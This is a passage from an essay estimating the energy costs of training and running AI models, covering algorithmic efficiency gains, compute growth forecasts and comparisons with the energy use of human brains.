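Current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they write much faster than people speak. At 6.4 joules per token, a model writing 100 tokens a second uses the 640 watts given above, about as much power as 32 human brains.

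A popular model can soon use more energy than it took to train. With the usual six operations per parameter per token for training, and leaving out reinforcement learning, the ratio of the two energies is

E_use / E_train = (2T_use / u_use) / (6T_train / u_train)

T_use is the number of tokens the model has written, T_train is the number it trained on, and each u is the share of the chips' rated efficiency that the work achieves. The number of parameters cancels out. With u at 10 per cent in use and 40 per cent in training, using the model has taken as much energy as training it once the model has written three-quarters as many tokens as it trained on.

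For the 50 GWh example, that is about 28 trillion tokens. If 100 million people each received 2,000 tokens a day, the model would generate that many in about 140 days. The chips would draw an average of 15 megawatts to serve them, so total consumption depends far more on the scale of use than on any one user's needs.

Solving even a very hard problem may take little energy compared with training a model. Suppose that each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof contained 15 tokens, and that the model wrote 1,000 tokens for every one in the finished proof. At 6.4 joules per token, the work would have used about 450 megawatt-hours, or about 1 per cent of the 50 GWh used in the training run. Nobody has published the real figure, but it would have to be about 100 times this estimate to equal the energy used in training.

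### How fast better algorithms cut the computation

Later models regularly reach the same level of intelligence with less computation, so the amount required is not fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that took 50 GWh of training would take about 8 GWh a year later and 0.2 GWh after three years. In the 2.7 years that GPUs have taken to double their efficiency, algorithms would become about 126 times as efficient.

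To compare models of different ages, Ho, Denain and colleagues had to put them all on one scale, because old and new models rarely take the same tests. They collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, and fitted the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A single number cannot capture every difference between models, and the fit was poor for some tests. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images.

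Other estimates of efficiency gains vary widely. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a sixtyfold annual gain for models matching a capability that has already been reached. One reader objected that this result depended heavily on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. The reader argued that later models could easily beat these models, and expected that excluding them would give a result close to earlier estimates.

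Part of the historical gain also came from one-time changes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of it to the transformer replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, in 2017 and 2018. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of training.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new method makes a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient but a large one four times as efficient. Gains measured on the largest models therefore can't show how capable a small machine could become.

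Reinforcement learning has raised capability with little change in pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's o3, a model trained to reason at length, but it scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

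Some of these gains only move computation from training to use, because a model that reasons at length writes many more tokens for each answer. Progress has still been faster since such models appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own index grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the previous two, and dates the acceleration to about April 2024.

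### If computing power grows more slowly

Electricity could still slow AI down without ruling out a superintelligence. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, while chips have become only about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that training energy grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training run grew at that rate from GPT-6 Astra's estimated 470 GWh, it would use about 17 TWh in 2029 and 57 TWh in 2030. Spread over six months, those runs would need about 4 GW and 13 GW for the chips alone. Each would exceed the power that the largest planned site should have by 2028, so continuing the trend would soon require several sites or faster improvement in chips.

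*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower growth in computing power would affect AI agents. It measures ability by time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a person. In the paper's model, time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and companies need computing power to discover better algorithms. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. From this, Whitfill and colleagues derive that the two growth rates must be proportional.

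If compute's exponential growth rate halved, time horizons would therefore take twice as long to double. Ho, Denain and colleagues put the recent doubling time at around five months. At that pace, time horizons would grow from one working day to 20 in about 22 months. At half the pace, this would take about 43 months.

The proportional relationship depends on the assumption that algorithms can't keep improving at full speed without more computing power. Kaplan's emphasis on computing power for research offers some support for this. But he also thinks that a company might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations, as 机器之心 reports. The two views are compatible if total computing power for research keeps growing while the final runs stay the same size. A shortage of electricity would then slow progress mainly by limiting the number of experiments.

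### What remains of the energy argument

Stiefel and Coggan are right that simulating a human brain in full biological detail is far beyond present technology. At the corrected Blue Brain rate, simulating one brain at normal speed would take about 25 times the world's average electricity use. Anyone who hopes to copy a particular person's mind by simulating every cell would have to wait for much better hardware or find out which details can be left out.

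Their broader point about the brain's efficiency also has support. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes the brain as orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI, but cautions that such comparisons mean little unless they specify the task and which energy costs they count.

This efficiency matters most for G, the number of brains a machine has to match. At 12 watts each, 8 billion brains use 96 GW, less than twice the average power of today's data centres. Running 8 billion copies of a model at 640 watts each would take about 5,000 GW for the chips alone, over one and a half times the world's average electricity use. One machine that outthinks any individual could run on existing electricity supplies, but a machine population the size of humanity could not at present efficiency.
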